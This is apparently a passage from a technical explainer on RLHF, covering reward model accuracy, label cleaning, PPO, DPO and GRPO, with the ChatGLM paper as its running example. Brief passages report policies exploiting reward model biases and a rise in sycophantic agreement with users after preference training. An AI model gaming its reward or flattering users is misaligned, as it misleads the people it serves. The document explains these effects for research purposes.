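The two developers used different test sets, so their results are probably not comparable, although Hou and colleagues think they are. Meta reports that its helpfulness reward model was right 63.2% of the time on Meta's helpfulness test set, 72.0% on Anthropic's and 80.0% on a set from Stanford. Since one model's accuracy can vary by 17 points between test sets, a 1-point difference between two models tested on different sets doesn't show which is more accurate.

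Comparing the two ChatGLM models is safer, since they were evaluated on the same test set. The larger one scored higher, though Hou and colleagues took the modest gain as a sign that size has limited benefits. Meta trained models of several sizes on increasing amounts of data and found that accuracy was still rising with more annotation. Disagreement between annotators probably explains less of ChatGLM's shortfall than it would elsewhere, because the test labels had been carefully checked.

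### Why 65% can be enough

Hou and colleagues remark that a reward model with an accuracy of 65% can still guide training, and leave the explanation to others. Part of it is that the mistakes are mostly on close calls. Meta broke down its helpfulness model's accuracy by how strongly the annotators had preferred the winner:

| Annotator's judgment of the chosen answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
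| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

If two answers are nearly as good as each other, rewarding the wrong one does little harm.

Random mistakes also cancel out, because training averages over many answers. If 101 independent judgments were each right 65% of the time, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But a reward model, like an AI judge, repeats its biases. Averaging won't remove a bias towards bullet points, for example, and the policy can exploit it, which leads to over-optimisation.

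Some reward model mistakes may be useful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which answers gain probability during training. In the simplest version of their model, the upward push on an answer is its current probability multiplied by its advantage (its reward minus the average reward), so a common mediocre answer can gain faster than a rare excellent one. Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer, worth 1, 1% of the time, a mediocre one, worth 0.5, 30% of the time, and answers worth 0 the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.16. The excellent answer gets a push of 0.01 × 0.84, or about 0.008, and the mediocre one gets 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.10, which is about twelve times as strong.

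If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01. Training then makes the mediocre answer slightly less likely and moves the policy directly towards the excellent one. The mistake would still lower the reward model's score on an accuracy test, because the mediocre answer should rank above the worthless ones. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, and show that mistakes about answers the policy almost never writes have little effect. Their proofs cover a single prompt with a fixed set of answers, so they explain how accuracy can mislead but not how often it does in a chat assistant.

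### Finding bad labels

Some of the errors come from the labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for suspect labels in the comparisons Anthropic had released. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders, then averaged the ten score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. In about 25% of pairs, the rejected answer scored higher on average, even though the models had been trained to score it lower.

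Wang and colleagues then sorted the data by average gap and trained new reward models on separate tenths of it. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing. The next two tenths included pairs such as two near-identical questions about what kind of running plan the user wanted, and models trained on them did about as well as guessing. The rest of the data was useful, although the tenth with the largest gaps was not the best to train on alone, possibly because those pairs teach a model to rely on simple patterns.

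Reversing the labels on the lowest group improved accuracy. For ambiguous pairs, Wang and colleagues used label smoothing, which treats each label as having a small chance α of being wrong. If α is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Smoothing therefore limits the gap between scores much as ChatGLM's extra term does, but it doesn't centre them.

Reversing labels is riskier than smoothing them. Ten models trained on the same data tend to learn the majority's preferences, so a pair labeled by someone with a different but reasonable view can look like a mistake. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to clean the validation data for their analysis, so the improvement partly reflects closer agreement with GPT-4.

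### Whether benchmark scores predict a better assistant

A developer can compare reward models by training a policy against each one, but this takes a lot of compute. Public benchmarks take less. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts on subjects including factual accuracy, maths and safety. For most of them, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A smaller set has prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, without scoring one correct answer, such as red, much higher than another, such as green.

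Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works in use. They first tried best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers (here, 16) and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers picked. They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

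Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped the policy. These had started from a different line of models than the policy or had trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished one. ChatGLM's reward model comes from the same line as its policy, since it starts from ChatGLM's own SFT model.

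Best-of-N sampling is an easier test because the policy never changes, so the reward model only has to score the kinds of answers the policy already writes. In PPO the answers shift toward whatever the reward model scores highly, which is likely to expose its weaknesses. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, across a range of settings. This would hide some of the damage from a reward model that helps at first and does harm later.

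Other researchers have found even weaker links between reward model benchmark scores and results after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a better policy, and that a reward model's specific weaknesses mattered more.

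Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted improvement better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. Accuracy usually became a better predictor when a mistake wasn't counted as an error if the rejected answer still scored below the policy's average, but the correlation stayed weak. The main experiments used another reward model in place of human judgment, so these results depend on how well that model reflects what people want.

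For assistants that adapt to individual users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a much higher correlation than other benchmarks with both best-of-N and PPO results. That may be because its test is closer to the intended use. For a general assistant, a benchmark can rule out bad reward models, but developers still need trial runs with their own policy and prompts to choose among the decent ones. Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely a reward model spreads its scores across responses to one prompt, which affects how fast the policy learns.

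### Reward models that explain their choice

A generative reward model writes a critique of the answers before it gives a verdict. The critique lets the model work through a hard comparison, and researchers can read it to see whether the stated reasons make sense.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train separate copies of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The two models' scores on three benchmarks differed by less than 1 point. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

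The critiques suggest why. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but its critique gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

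Lai and colleagues then counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons also matched a reference explanation. This stricter score correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The comparison covers only a few reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, produced a policy that collapsed, which probably had a large influence on the figures. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. A model may also write a sensible explanation that had little to do with its verdict.

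Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to give correct verdicts, which raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2%. But the policy trained against it averaged 57.6 across eight tests, slightly below the 58.1 averaged by a policy trained against the original reward model. When they trained the reward model to give matching reasons as well, the policy averaged 59.7.

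### Writing the criteria down first

A rubric sets out what a good answer to a particular prompt must do. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote a weighted list of criteria for each prompt before training began. A smaller model wrote short programs to check exact requirements, such as a word limit. During training, a language model marked each criterion as met (1 point), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and separately rated the whole answer out of 10.

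For the Beijing itinerary, the rubric might give a weight of 3 to staying within the budget, 2 to covering three days and 1 to practical transport. A plan that meets the first two and half meets the last scores (3 + 2 + 0.5) / 6, or 0.92. If its overall rating is 7 out of 10 and the two scores count equally, the reward is their average, 0.81. If the user had also asked for at most 300 words and the plan ran over, the program would include a score of 0 in the average and the reward would fall to 0.54.

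This reward has a fixed scale from 0 to 1 and a stated reason for most of the points, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. It may still not be comparable across prompts, since one rubric can be stricter than another. The method raised a general-purpose model's score on RewardBench 2 from 80.0 to 85.1. Four policies trained with the reward gained between 4.7 and 8.7 points on average across five tests of writing and instruction following. These gains are measured against the same policies before training, so they don't show that rubrics work better than a reward model trained on human choices.

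The method needs no human comparisons, which saves money but also removes human judgment from the reward. If GPT-5 leaves out something users care about, only the overall rating can make up for it, and a language model also produces that rating.

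## Optimising the policy against the reward model

PPO trains the policy in iterations. In each one, the policy generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the training system uses the scores to make a few small updates to the policy. It then discards the answers and starts again with the updated policy.

### One PPO iteration

As the policy writes, the system records the probability of every token it draws. It also subtracts the KL penalty from each answer's score.

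A score for the whole answer doesn't show which of its several hundred tokens earned it. The critic helps by predicting, before each token, the reward that the finished answer will get. If the prediction rises after a token, that token probably improved the answer. Take plan C, the Beijing itinerary from the first section, which earned a final reward of 1.0 when the critic had predicted 0.7. Suppose the prediction changed at three points, and count the whole KL penalty at the end for simplicity:

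| Token | Prediction before | Prediction after | Change | Final reward minus prediction before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hostel" (cheap lodging) | 0.7 | 1.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| "taxi" (an expensive ride) | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| "total" (starts adding up the costs) | 0.8 | 1.0, the actual reward | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Either of the last two columns could serve as the token's advantage. The changes isolate each token's contribution, but they are only as accurate as the critic's predictions. The last column uses the actual reward, but it also credits or blames a token for everything that came after it, which adds noise. PPO systems usually blend the two using generalised advantage estimation.

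The system then updates the policy. For each token y_t in an answer to prompt x, it calculates the ratio

ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_<t is the answer so far, π_old is the policy that wrote the answer and π_θ is the policy as updated since. The ratio starts at 1. With A_t for the token's advantage, PPO maximises the average over all tokens of

min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ).

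The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. A common value for ε is 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose "hostel" had a probability of 20% when the policy wrote plan C, and its advantage is 0.3. A first update raises the probability to 22%, so the ratio is 1.1. This is within the limits, so both terms equal 1.1 × 0.3, or 0.33. Making "hostel" more probable would still increase the objective, so the next update raises its probability again. Later the probability reaches 26% and the ratio 1.3. The first term is now 1.3 × 0.3, or 0.39, but the second clips the ratio to 1.2, which gives 0.36. The minimum stays at 0.36 however probable "hostel" becomes, so the token no longer affects the update.

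The clip removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in the right direction, but it doesn't block corrections when the probability moves the wrong way. "Taxi" has an advantage of −0.2, and suppose its probability was 10%. If it falls to 7%, the unclipped term is −0.14 and the clipped term is −0.16. The minimum is the clipped term, so PPO stops pushing the probability down. But all tokens depend on the same parameters, and updates meant for other tokens might raise "taxi" to 13%. The unclipped term would then be −0.26 and the clipped term −0.24. The minimum would be the unclipped term, so PPO would still push the probability back down.

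The limits apply to each iteration separately, so the probability of "Hostel" could rise from 20% to 24% in one iteration, to 28.8% in the next, and to near certainty within nine. Because the clip only limits how fast the policy changes, the KL penalty has to limit the total change.

Generating the answers takes the most compute, so the system usually splits the batch into several parts and makes an update on each. It also trains the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. For the start of plan C, the squared difference is (1.0 − 0.7)², or 0.09.

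Hou and colleagues trained the policy and critic for about 600 to 800 iterations, both with a learning rate of 1e-6. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each step moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate, so even 800 steps in the same direction would shift it by only about 0.0008. The RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade*, which uses no critic, has similar settings, with a learning rate of 2e-6 and about 800 steps. Each step scores eight answers to each of 128 prompts, for a total of about 820,000 answers, ten times the number of preference pairs used to train its reward model.

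### The loss in the ChatGLM paper is shorthand

Hou and colleagues write the reinforcement learning part of their loss as

L_r = −Σ r(x, y_g),

the negative sum of the rewards for the generated answers y_g. This expresses the aim of the training, but gradient descent can't minimise it as written. Gradient descent needs to know how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Once the policy has written an answer, the reward model's score for that text is a fixed number, and changing the policy's parameters doesn't change it. (The KL penalty does contain the policy's probabilities, but PPO treats it as a fixed number too.)

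The parameters affect the reward only by making some answers more likely than others. The expected reward for a prompt is Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y), summed over all possible answers. Its gradient is

Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π_θ(y|x) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x),

because ∇π = π ∇log π. The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the policy, so the system can estimate it from a batch of rollouts. It multiplies each answer's reward by the direction that would make the answer more probable, and averages the results. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average.

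Before the first update, when every ratio is 1, PPO's clipped objective has this same gradient, estimated with advantages. The objective is called a surrogate because it stands in for the expected reward, and a PPO system minimises its negative as the loss. Anyone reimplementing ChatGLM's pipeline has to combine the surrogate with the term that the paper adds to L_r to preserve the model's existing abilities.

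### Simpler methods and what they leave out

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the PPO pipeline "computationally brittle" because it involves four large models and many settings. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are alternatives that leave out the critic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out both the critic and generation during training. Rejection sampling has no critic either, and it ignores the poor answers.

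| Method | Generates answers during training? | Learns from poor answers? | Models in use during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Policy, critic, reward model, reference model |
| RLOO and GRPO | Yes | Yes | Policy, reward model and, with a KL penalty, reference model |
| DPO | No | Yes | Policy and reference model |
| Rejection sampling | No, only beforehand | No | Policy |

**RLOO and GRPO** sample several answers to each prompt from the policy and use their average score as the baseline. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others, while GRPO compares it with the average of the whole group. This baseline replaces a critic, which saves memory and avoids the instability of training one (*OpenSearch-VL*, 2026). Standard GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss.

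Without a critic, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If an itinerary with a hostel and an expensive taxi scores higher than the others in its group, training makes both "hostel" and "taxi" more probable. This error should even out over many groups, because itineraries with expensive taxis will score worse on average, but training then needs more sampled answers.

*Nemotron-Cascade* describes a further simplification, which is to make only one update on each batch, so that the policy being updated is always the one that wrote the answers. Every ratio is then exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. With the KL penalty removed too, GRPO reduces to the basic REINFORCE method of 1992 with rewards normalised within each group. The reasoning stage of *GLM-5* uses groups of 32 answers and clips the ratio at 0.8 and 1.28, which gives token probabilities more room to rise than to fall.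 The report also describes the training as entirely on-policy, and if that means a single update per batch, these limits have no effect.

Other methods change the ratio. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) presents GSPO, which Qwen's developers used for their later Qwen3 models. GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios over the whole answer and clips it to between 0.9997 and 1.0004. Because the token ratios multiply, a 300-token answer can still become about 13% more probable before clipping takes effect (1.0004³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.13). In the paper's experiments, which tested mathematics and programming rather than chat, GSPO learned faster than GRPO for the same computation.

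**DPO** trains on preference pairs directly. It rests on a mathematical result about the policy that RLHF is looking for. If the aim is to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model π_0, the best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = π_0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_0(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

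So a policy and its reference model together imply a reward for every answer. The Z(x) term is awkward to calculate, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards, just as any constant added to a prompt's scores does in the reward model's loss. Putting the implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_0(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_0(y_l|x)] ).

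At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training brings the first logarithm to 3 and the second to −7. The difference is 10, multiplying it by β gives 1, and the loss falls to 0.31.

The loss would be just as low with logarithms of −5 and −15, but the policy would be about 150 times less likely to write the preferred answer than before. In a 300-token answer, each token's probability only has to fall by an average of 1.7% for this to happen. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a Polish language model, describes this fault. The model's developers chose a variant called DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. The penalty helps most when the two answers differ by only a few words, because lowering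 the probability of the shared text makes both answers less likely.

The original version of DPO needs no reward model, but Hou and colleagues trained one and used it to build the pairs. Suppose the SFT model writes four Beijing itineraries, and the reward model scores them at 1.1, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.2. The plans that scored 1.1 and −0.2 can form a pair. Human comparisons are needed only to train the reward model, so the developer can make pairs for as many new prompts as it likes. The reward model will rank some pairs wrongly, but choosing answers with widely separated scores should avoid many close calls.

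**Rejection sampling** is simpler still. The developer would keep the itinerary that scored 1.1, discard the other three, and fine-tune the model on it as if a person had written it. The model doesn't learn what was wrong with the itinerary that scored −0.2, and if all four were poor, it would imitate the least bad one.

DPO and rejection sampling both learn from existing answers. As the policy changes, it may make new mistakes, which will not be in the data unless the developer stops to generate new answers. Hou and colleagues expected PPO to produce better results because it always trains on answers from the latest policy.

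### PPO against DPO

They tested this on AlignBench, a set of 683 questions in Chinese. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10:

| ChatGLM model | After SFT | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion parameters | 4.58 | 4.80 | 4.90 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 |

Both methods improved on the SFT model, and PPO finished ahead by 0.10 and 0.07. The paper gives no error bars. If the difference between two models' grades had a standard deviation of about 2 points across the 683 questions, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.08, so the gap between the larger models could easily be due to chance. Of those larger models, the PPO one did better in advanced Chinese, basic language tasks and logic, while the DPO one did better in mathematics, writing, open questions and role play.

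PPO won with shorter answers than DPO, which strengthens the case for PPO if GPT-4 favours length. DPO's answers averaged 428 tokens to PPO's 237 at 6 billion parameters, and 411 to 380 at 32 billion. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* also cites evidence that DPO can exploit length, and that wrong labels can distort the policy it produces.

A single run of each method is also a weak test, especially of PPO. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards helpful answers and another towards unhelpful ones, then took the difference between their parameters. They did this with three random seeds for each method. The three differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with DPO, where 1 means identical directions, but only 0.257 with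 PPO. Models with different parameters can still behave alike, but a developer has less reason to expect a second run to give the same outcome with PPO than with DPO.

Later comparisons disagree about which method is best. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, reports that Xu and colleagues found carefully tuned PPO superior. It also reports a study by Ivison and colleagues in which PPO improved results by 2.5% over DPO, while better preference data improved them by 8%. The review puts PPO's training cost at four to eight times that of the simpler methods and recommends it mainly when the preference data covers too few kinds of answers. For most developers with moderate resources, it recommends SimPO. This variant of DPO drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over an answer's length.

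Bielik's developers trained a Polish reward model and ran PPO against it, but saw no improvement over DPO. *R3* (2025) likewise reports that DPO was generally stronger and more stable than GRPO when both used reward models of similar size. It attributes GRPO's weaker results to poorly calibrated scores from these generative reward models. DPO uses only the ranking of two answers, so poor calibration affects it less.

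*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that changing the reward had a much larger effect than the usual gap between PPO and DPO. Its method replaces the single Bradley-Terry score with several dimensions, which can represent cyclic preferences that one score cannot. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method reached a 56.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that uses an AI judge and corrects for length. GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model reached 41.9%. The new method also beat DPO and SimPO on three other chat benchmarks. All these results come from the paper that introduced the method and need independent confirmation.

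The comparisons suggest that methods which generate answers during training have a small advantage over DPO if the reward model is good and the developer tunes them well. DPO may do better if the reward model is poorly calibrated or the budget is limited. The quality of the preferences seems to matter more than the choice of method.

### What developers used in 2025 and 2026

Technical reports from this period mostly name GRPO, or a method derived from it, as their reinforcement learning algorithm. They also distinguish between training on chat preferences and training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. This holds for *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *Olmo 3* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), as well as for the GLM and Nemotron reports:

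| Report | Chat preferences | Checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | RL with a reward model trained on human preferences, an AI judge and fixed rules | A separate reasoning stage, mainly with fixed rules |
| *GLM-4.5* | RL with a reward model trained on human preferences, AI feedback and fixed rules | Separate stages for reasoning and for agents |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | GRPO against a 72-billion-parameter reward model | GRPO afterwards, one subject at a time |
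| *Olmo 3* | DPO | A method based on GRPO, afterwards |
| *GLM-5* | RL with fixed rules and two kinds of reward model | A method based on GRPO, beforehand |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | GRPO with a generative reward model and rubrics | GRPO with fixed rules and test cases |
| *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* | A separate stage called "Alignment RL" | GSPO, in a stage called "General RL" |

Stage names vary in meaning between reports, so "General RL" includes chat preferences in the Qwen3 and GLM reports but means training on checkable answers in the Keye report. The developers in the table all release their models for others to run. OpenAI and Anthropic publish less about their algorithms, so the table may not describe ChatGPT or Claude.

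The split exists mainly because a program can check a mathematical answer more reliably than a reward model can score it. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes removing mathematics and competitive programming prompts from the RLHF stage. In early experiments, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 2%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, without a neural reward model because its researchers found that the policy could exploit one in large-scale training, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a related reason for using only checkable tasks: a reward model's noise could drown out the useful signal.

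The developer of a general assistant can't rely on automatic checks alone, since no program can check whether a travel plan is appealing. One alternative is to add a reward model's score to other signals. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) describes running GRPO on a weighted sum of accuracy, format, a repetition penalty, and the score from a reward model trained on human preferences.

GLM's developers vary the reward by task. *GLM-4.5* describes a balanced set of only about 5,000 prompts, in 139 narrow categories, for broad improvement. *GLM-5* explains that its developers combine several kinds of reward because each has different strengths and weaknesses. Fixed rules are precise but cover little. Reward models that output a single score give consistent signals but are easier for the policy to exploit. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

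*Olmo 3* is the clearest recent case of a developer using DPO for chat, but humans did not choose the preferred answer in most of its training pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data included 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the "preferred" answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the "rejected" answer, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more covered longer conversations. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the next training stage. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone raised the rate less than training on the pairs from large and small models.

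Later training on checkable tasks can also undo the gains from preference training. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT, 78.6 after DPO and 74.2 after 750 steps of training on checkable tasks. Extending this last stage to 2,300 steps raised its score on IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1, but lowered its AlpacaEval score to 69.1, the same as before DPO. The 7-billion-parameter version didn't show this decline. It scored 43.9 after SFT, 50.6 after DPO and 52.1 after training on checkable tasks.

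*DeepSeek-V4* departs furthest from ChatGLM's pipeline. It replaces reward models that output a single score with the policy itself, which judges answers against rubrics and is trained to judge and answer at the same time. The paper reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. However, a policy that grades its own answers may overlook its own faults, while a fixed reward model from another source would at least have different faults.

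DeepSeek's developers also used reinforcement learning only to train specialist models. They then combined more than ten of these into one assistant through on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. *GLM-5* describes a similar final stage, which keeps PPO's clipped objective but replaces the advantage with the logarithm of the ratio of the specialist's probability to the new model's. If a specialist gives "hostel" a probability of 40% and the new model gives it 20%, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69. Every token gets its own advantage, so this stage needs no critic or reward model and only one answer per prompt. DeepSeek's developers found estimates based on only the chosen token too noisy, so they compare the models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

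## Controlling variation in the reward

PPO, RLOO and GRPO make an answer more likely if it scores above a baseline and less likely if it scores below. It therefore matters whether an answer scores highly because it is good or because the reward model gives high scores to every answer to that prompt.

Papers on RLHF use "reward variance" to mean several things. Between-prompt variance is the variation in average reward from one prompt or task to another. Developers try to remove it because it carries no information about which answer is better. The policy learns from within-prompt variance, which is the variation in reward among answers to the same prompt, so developers try to preserve it. Gradient noise is random error in the direction of an update. It arises because a batch contains only a few of the answers the policy could have written, and a poor baseline makes it worse.

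### How much of the variation comes from the prompts

Let μ(x) be the average reward of the policy's answers to prompt x, and σ²(x) the variance of those rewards. The total variance then splits into two parts,

Var(r) = Var[μ(x)] + E[σ²(x)],

which are the between-prompt variance and the average within-prompt variance.

Suppose half the prompts in a batch ask for creative writing and half for mathematics. Answers to each writing prompt have an average reward of 3, and answers to each maths prompt have an average of −1. The rewards for answers to any one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall average is 1, and every prompt's average is 2 away from it, so the between-prompt variance is 2², or 4. The within-prompt variance is 0.5², or 0.25. Differences between prompts therefore account for about 94% of the total variance of 4.25.

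If the training system uses the overall average of 1 as the baseline for every answer, a poor poem beats a good proof:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus the overall average | Reward minus the average for its own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor poem | 2.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Good proof | −0.4 | −1.4 | +0.6 |

Updating on these two answers would make the poem more likely and the proof less likely, even though the poem is worse than most of the policy's poems and the proof is better than most of its proofs.

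Hou and colleagues found such differences in ChatGLM's rewards within tasks as well as between them. They attribute the differences to the arbitrary level of the scores, the style and length of the answers, and the reward model's ability to tell good answers from bad, which varies by task.

### ChatGLM's reference answer

Their remedy is to compare each new answer with an older one. Before PPO starts, the system generates one answer to each training prompt, called the reference answer. During PPO, it subtracts the reference answer's score from the score of every new answer to that prompt. If y_g is the new answer and y_ref the reference, the reward becomes

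[r(x, y_g) − r(x, y_ref)] − β log[π_θ(y_g|x) / π_0(y_g|x)],

where the last term is the KL penalty. Any constant that the reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt cancels out. In the Beijing example, plan C scored 1.1 before the penalty. If the reference itinerary scored 0.8, plan C now gets 0.3.

Hou and colleagues argue that scoring each new answer relative to a reference answer suits the reward model, which learned from pairs and should be better at comparing two answers than at grading one. At the start of training, the new answers are much like the reference answers, so the average reward is near zero. Hou and colleagues used no other normalisation of rewards or advantages.

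Subtracting the reference answer's score helps even though ChatGLM's PPO also has a critic to supply a baseline, because the critic has to learn its predictions. In the example above, it would have to learn that writing earns about 3 and maths about −1, and its baseline would be poor until it did. After the subtraction, expected rewards differ between prompts only because some reference answers are better than others. The standard deviation of the expected rewards falls from 2 to 0.5, which leaves the critic much less to learn.

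### Why a baseline doesn't change the goal

Subtracting a different number for each prompt might seem to change what the policy is learning to do, but it doesn't. The expected gradient for a prompt is Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x). Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the reward removes this term from it:

Σ_y π_θ(y|x) b(x) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = b(x) Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = b(x) ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0.

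The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so changing the parameters doesn't change their sum. The proof holds only if b(x) is independent of the answer it is subtracted from. The score of a reference answer generated beforehand meets this condition, and so does the average score of other rollouts for the same prompt.

The overall average also meets it, which means that even the baseline that favoured the poor poem gives the right gradient on average. Suppose that for one maths prompt the policy writes a good proof half the time, with a reward of −0.5, and a bad proof the other half, with a reward of −1.5. For a policy with two equally likely answers, the push towards the good proof is half the advantage when the good proof comes up, and minus half the advantage when the bad one does:

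| Baseline | Push when the good proof comes up | Push when the bad proof comes up | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average, 1 | −0.75 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| This prompt's average, −1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

With the overall average as the baseline, the policy learns to write good proofs mainly because it receives an even larger penalty for bad ones. The average push is the same in both rows, but the individual pushes in the first row have a standard deviation of 1. A bad baseline like this wastes samples, because the system would need 16 answers just to reduce the random error in the average push to 0.25, the size of the push itself.

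A baseline can do more harm when PPO makes several updates on one batch. The proof covers only the first update, when every probability ratio is 1. After that, PPO clips answers with positive and negative advantages at different limits, so the choice of baseline can affect which answers stop contributing to the update.

### How noisy each baseline is

A reference answer is a random draw, so it is sometimes unusually good, and then most new answers to that prompt get negative advantages. If the reference and the new answer come from the same policy, each reward has a variance of σ², and these add to give the advantage a variance of 2σ².

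RLOO reduces this by averaging. With K answers to a prompt, its baseline is the mean of K − 1 of them, which has a variance of σ²/(K − 1). The advantage then has a variance of

σ² [1 + 1/(K − 1)].

These are the values in the writing and maths example, where σ² is 0.25:

| Baseline | Variance of the advantage |
|---|---|
| Overall average | 4.25 |
| One reference answer | 0.50 |
| Mean of 3 other rollouts (K = 4) | 0.33 |
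| Mean of 7 other rollouts (K = 8) | 0.29 |
| Mean of 15 other rollouts (K = 16) | 0.27 |
| The exact average for the prompt | 0.25 |

Larger advantages generally make updates noisier, although the variance of the advantage is not the same as gradient noise. In this example, a single reference removes 88% of the variance, and larger groups remove little more. However, one reference works better than the overall average only if the variance between prompts is greater than the variance within them. On a narrow set of similar prompts, it could add more noise than it removes.

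Generating a group of answers for each prompt also reduces the number of prompts a batch can cover. A batch of 1,024 answers covers 1,024 prompts with one answer each, but only 128 with eight each. ChatGLM's system generates each reference answer only once and can reuse it whenever the prompt comes up again.

But a reused reference becomes outdated. If the policy improves until its answers score 1 point above the references on average, nearly every answer gets a positive advantage. ChatGLM's critic can learn to predict this gap and subtract it, but a method without a critic would need fresh references. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, ReMax, whose baseline is the score of the current policy's greedy answer, written by always choosing the most probable token. A greedy answer has no sampling noise, although it may score consistently higher or lower than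 the policy's average answer.

GRPO's baseline includes the answer it is judging. This breaks the independence condition, but harmlessly, because

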